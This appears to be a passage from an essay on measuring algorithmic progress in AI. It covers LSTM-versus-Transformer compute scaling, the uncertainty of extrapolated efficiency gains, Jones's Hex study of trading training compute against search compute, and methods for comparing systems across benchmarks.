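Here *C* is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on this text. The LSTM had A = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and the Transformer had A = 86.2 and α = 0.093.

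The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. For the LSTM to reach the same loss, its compute must grow in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's by about 10^0.39, or 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4.

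Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and adding the other improvements gives a total gain of 3,360 times. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data.

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure depends on extrapolating the curves to budgets over 10,000 times larger. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller would reduce the total to 485, and making it 25% larger would raise the total to 35,860. More careful tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is much better than the evidence for its size at the scale of modern models.

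This finding also means that the rate of progress depends on the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers in which only the amount of compute changes. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, a growth rate of zero.

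The true figure is probably not exactly zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts also grew with compute. The advantage was 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

Some improvements are useless on small models. In tests for *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), several advances that depend on large amounts of compute had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this, with capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. With T = 1,000, the same improvement raises capability from 100,000 to 1 million.

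Progress at a fixed small scale looks slower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Efficiency at this scale improved by about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026. Entrants saved time during the contest almost entirely by using fewer FLOP, and other improvements sped up training by a factor of only 1.1. But entrants tune their programs for this one target, and the contest's founder expects some of their tricks to fail on larger models.

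### Jones's exchange rate between training and running

A system can reach the same performance with more training and less computation per answer, or the reverse. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played 1,024 games against each opponent, and their Elo ratings were calculated from the results. Jones set zero on the Elo scale to the rating of a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

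In the range where more training helped, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. Doubling it therefore added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two-thirds of games against the weaker version.

During training, every network searched 64 nodes per move. For the second experiment, Jones took snapshots of the networks trained on the 9 × 9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 nodes per move. At equal strength, a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the running compute by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum search of one node.

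Suppose one player takes 10¹⁵ FLOP to train and 1.5 billion FLOP to choose each move. By Jones's rate, a player trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP would need only 100 million per move to be equally strong. The second player takes 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP more to train but uses 1.4 billion fewer on each move, so its total compute is higher until each player has made about 6.4 million moves, and lower after that.

Jones had expected a gain in strength to take much less running compute than training compute, and was surprised that the rates were so similar. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

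The exchange rate of 10 to 15 comes from one game, one board size and one method. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) applied AlphaZero's method to two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Strength rose with training compute at similar rates in both, but Jones's Hex data gave a different rate. The difference could come from the games or from the way Jones enlarged his networks. Either way, the exchange rate from Hex is unlikely to hold exactly elsewhere.

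Language models allow a similar trade. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. The switch also made each answer substantially more expensive.

An old system's training and running compute therefore need separate figures. Adding them gives a meaningful total only for a stated number of moves or answers. The exchange rate between them can't produce a single figure for a hand-written chess engine, because it works in multiples, and any multiple of the engine's zero training compute is still zero. Estimating the engine's effective compute requires first fixing the training compute of the reference system, then finding how much running compute that system needs to match the engine.

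### Old tests and new systems

Critics can object that fixed-performance studies judge new systems on tasks that nobody builds them for. AlexNet's developers tuned it for the 79.1% accuracy it reached, but EfficientNet's developers were aiming much higher. EfficientNet might have needed even less compute if they had tuned it for 79.1%. Loss on old newspaper text also misses much of what later training adds to a language model, such as the ability to follow instructions.

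Fixed performance levels also leave out the progress that first made a task possible. Hernandez and Brown start counting in 2012, when AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had achieved, so they don't count the compute that earlier methods would have needed to reach it. They suggest that in Go, scaling up an early game-playing network to match AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They therefore thought that their figure of 44 might greatly understate progress in image recognition.

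Compute ratios between eras are meaningful only if the test stays the same. An accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet was the same level of performance in 2019 as in 2012. The tasks in Nordhaus's index of computer power, by contrast, change over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses old text collections because researchers had tested models on them for years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines estimates for language and images partly because both hold performance fixed and measure compute in FLOP. The estimates are close, with the required compute halving every 8.4 months for language and every 9 months for images.

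Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months for the image estimate, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The reply still holds for the compute an old achievement requires, but it doesn't address the complaint that a new system may do things the old test didn't measure.

A partial solution is to link tests through models that have taken more than one of them. Early language models would all score zero on a very hard mathematics test, and recent ones would get nearly everything right on an easy test of common sense, so neither test can rank both groups. But models in between have taken several tests of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty. The method resembles Hyatt's advice to connect distant chess engines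 through a chain of intermediate ones.

Linking tests allows a longer comparison, but it requires treating capability as a single number. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests without making them equally good at real work, which would make the efficiency gains look too large. Epoch AI guesses that this effect is fairly small, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.
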